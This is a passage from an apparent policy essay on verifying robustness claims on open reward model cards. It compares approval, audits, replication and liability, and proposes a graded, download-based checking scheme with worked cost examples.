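Approval before release is the only main proposal that protects the first user. A reviewer who knows about every study can also correct selective reporting, as the FDA's antidepressant reviews suggest. But a reviewer would have to understand each reward model and finish before it became obsolete, perhaps within a few months. The developer could also publish the weights from a country that didn't require approval. For most reward models, requiring approval would add a lot of administrative work for a modest benefit.

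Auditing widely used models would focus effort where mistakes spread furthest. But a model becomes popular only after release, so early users have to rely on an unchecked claim, and many teams may have trained on the model's scores before the audit is finished. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because one team's automated system can download the same weights thousands of times.

Supporters of open replication can point to Wang's test, which needed no one's permission and which anyone can repeat. However, every user would rather someone else did the replication, and outsiders cannot replicate what the developer never described.

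Liability for false claims puts little burden on honest developers in advance, but it is slow. Workado ran the advertisements in question until June 2024, the FTC announced its case in April 2025, and the order became final that August. A team that wasted a month of training because it relied on a false claim would also struggle to show that the reward model was to blame rather than the team's own settings.

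People who release open models have a serious objection to mandatory checks of any kind. The cost could deter both small developers and large companies from releasing reward models, since large companies can use theirs internally and gain only some goodwill from publishing them. If developers stopped releasing models, there could be less evidence about robustness, because users could not run or test the models themselves and would depend more on closed services that outsiders cannot inspect.

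Any estimate of how many releases an audit rule would prevent is a guess, but the objection is strong enough to rule out requiring an audit for every upload. It has much less force against requiring one only when the model card claims robustness, because a developer can avoid the audit by deleting that sentence. Developers should likewise be liable for false claims but not for faults they have disclosed. Otherwise, developers like the Norwegian students would have good reason to publish only their best result.

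### A graded scheme

A check is worth doing if it saves users more than it costs. As an invented example, suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being false and an outside check would catch a false claim 80% of the time.

| Claim | Loss per team if false | Expected saving per team | Cost of check | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout changes cost less than 5 points of accuracy | $100 | $8 | $1,000 | 125 |
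| Safe for 400 steps of reinforcement learning | $2,000 | $160 | $10,000 | 63 |

With 80 teams, the training claim would be worth checking but the layout claim would not, even though checking the training claim costs ten times as much. The calculation leaves out harm to people who later use a badly trained policy model, so the real thresholds should be lower. No single team will spend $10,000 to save $160, so a hub, a research funder or a group of users has to share the cost, or a developer with revenue has to pay it.

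A hub could apply the following scheme, which is based on this reasoning, without a new law. The download thresholds are judgements, and someone with better information about real users should replace them.

| Claim on the card | Under 1,000 downloads a month | 1,000 to 20,000 | Over 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or "not tested" | No check | No check | No check, but the hub displays a notice that reliability is untested |
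| Accuracy on named pairs | Developer publishes the set-up, pairs and scores | Outsider reruns the test | Outsider tests new pairs |
| Loss below a margin after a stated change | The same, with a plan published beforehand | Outsider reruns the test and adds one change | Outsider tests new pairs and adds one change |
| Better results under best-of-N or reinforcement learning | Developer publishes the results of every run | Outsider inspects the raw logs and repeats the best-of-N test, if claimed | Outsider repeats the claimed optimisation with a separate measure of quality |

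A claim about a use where mistakes are serious, such as ranking medical advice, moves one column to the right. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer has 90 days to arrange the check. After that, an unchecked claim can stay on the card only with the label "not independently checked". Developers don't have to withdraw a model, which addresses most of the concern that these checks would deter releases.

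Developers could try to stay below a download threshold by publishing a new version every month, so the hub should add up downloads across versions that make the same claim. Each version still needs its own evidence. Some developers will accept the label rather than have their claims checked, and users will have to decide how much that matters to them.

### The example release under the scheme

The original card's only robustness claim was the word "robust", which fits none of the rows. The hub would ask the developer to replace it with a specific claim or with "not tested". Suppose the developer claims that layout changes lower accuracy by less than 5 points on average and makes no claim about reinforcement learning.

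The model has 400 downloads in its first month. The developer publishes the test plan, the 1,600 pairs and the verdicts before and after each change. The forum team can rerun all the tests in an afternoon, though it would learn more by adding typos to the pairs.

When a reward model has 8,000 downloads a month, an outsider reruns the published test and adds one change. The rerun can expose a wrong set-up or an arithmetic mistake, but it can't show whether the developer was lucky in choosing the test pairs.

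At 25,000 downloads, the claim has to be tested on new pairs, and the outsider has to decide how many. With 1,600 pairs, an honest developer whose true loss is 3 points would fail about one time in three. About 2,900 pairs would raise the chance of passing to 90%. At Skywork's estimated labelling costs, labelling that many would cost between $290 and about $2,000, plus the cost of collecting the pairs. The developer and the outsider should agree on the number of pairs before anyone sees a result, and publish that number.

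The card could then carry this invented entry:

> A university group tested version 1.0 on 2,900 new pairs. We paid for the labelling. The group chose the pairs, saw all our earlier results and could publish without our approval. Layout changes lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 4.6), which supports our claim. The group also used 700 more pairs to test numbered lists, which we had not tested. Numbered lists lowered accuracy by 6.1 points (3.7 to 8.5), so our claim does not cover them.

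This check doesn't help the startup that wants to train against the model, and the card makes that clear. If the startup trains anyway and its policy model improves for 400 steps, it could send its logs to the developer, who might then be tempted to add "safe for reinforcement learning" to the card. Because the model is downloaded 25,000 times a month, an outsider would need to repeat the training to support that claim. The developer can avoid that expense by writing only that one user reported a successful run with one named policy model, and linking to the logs.
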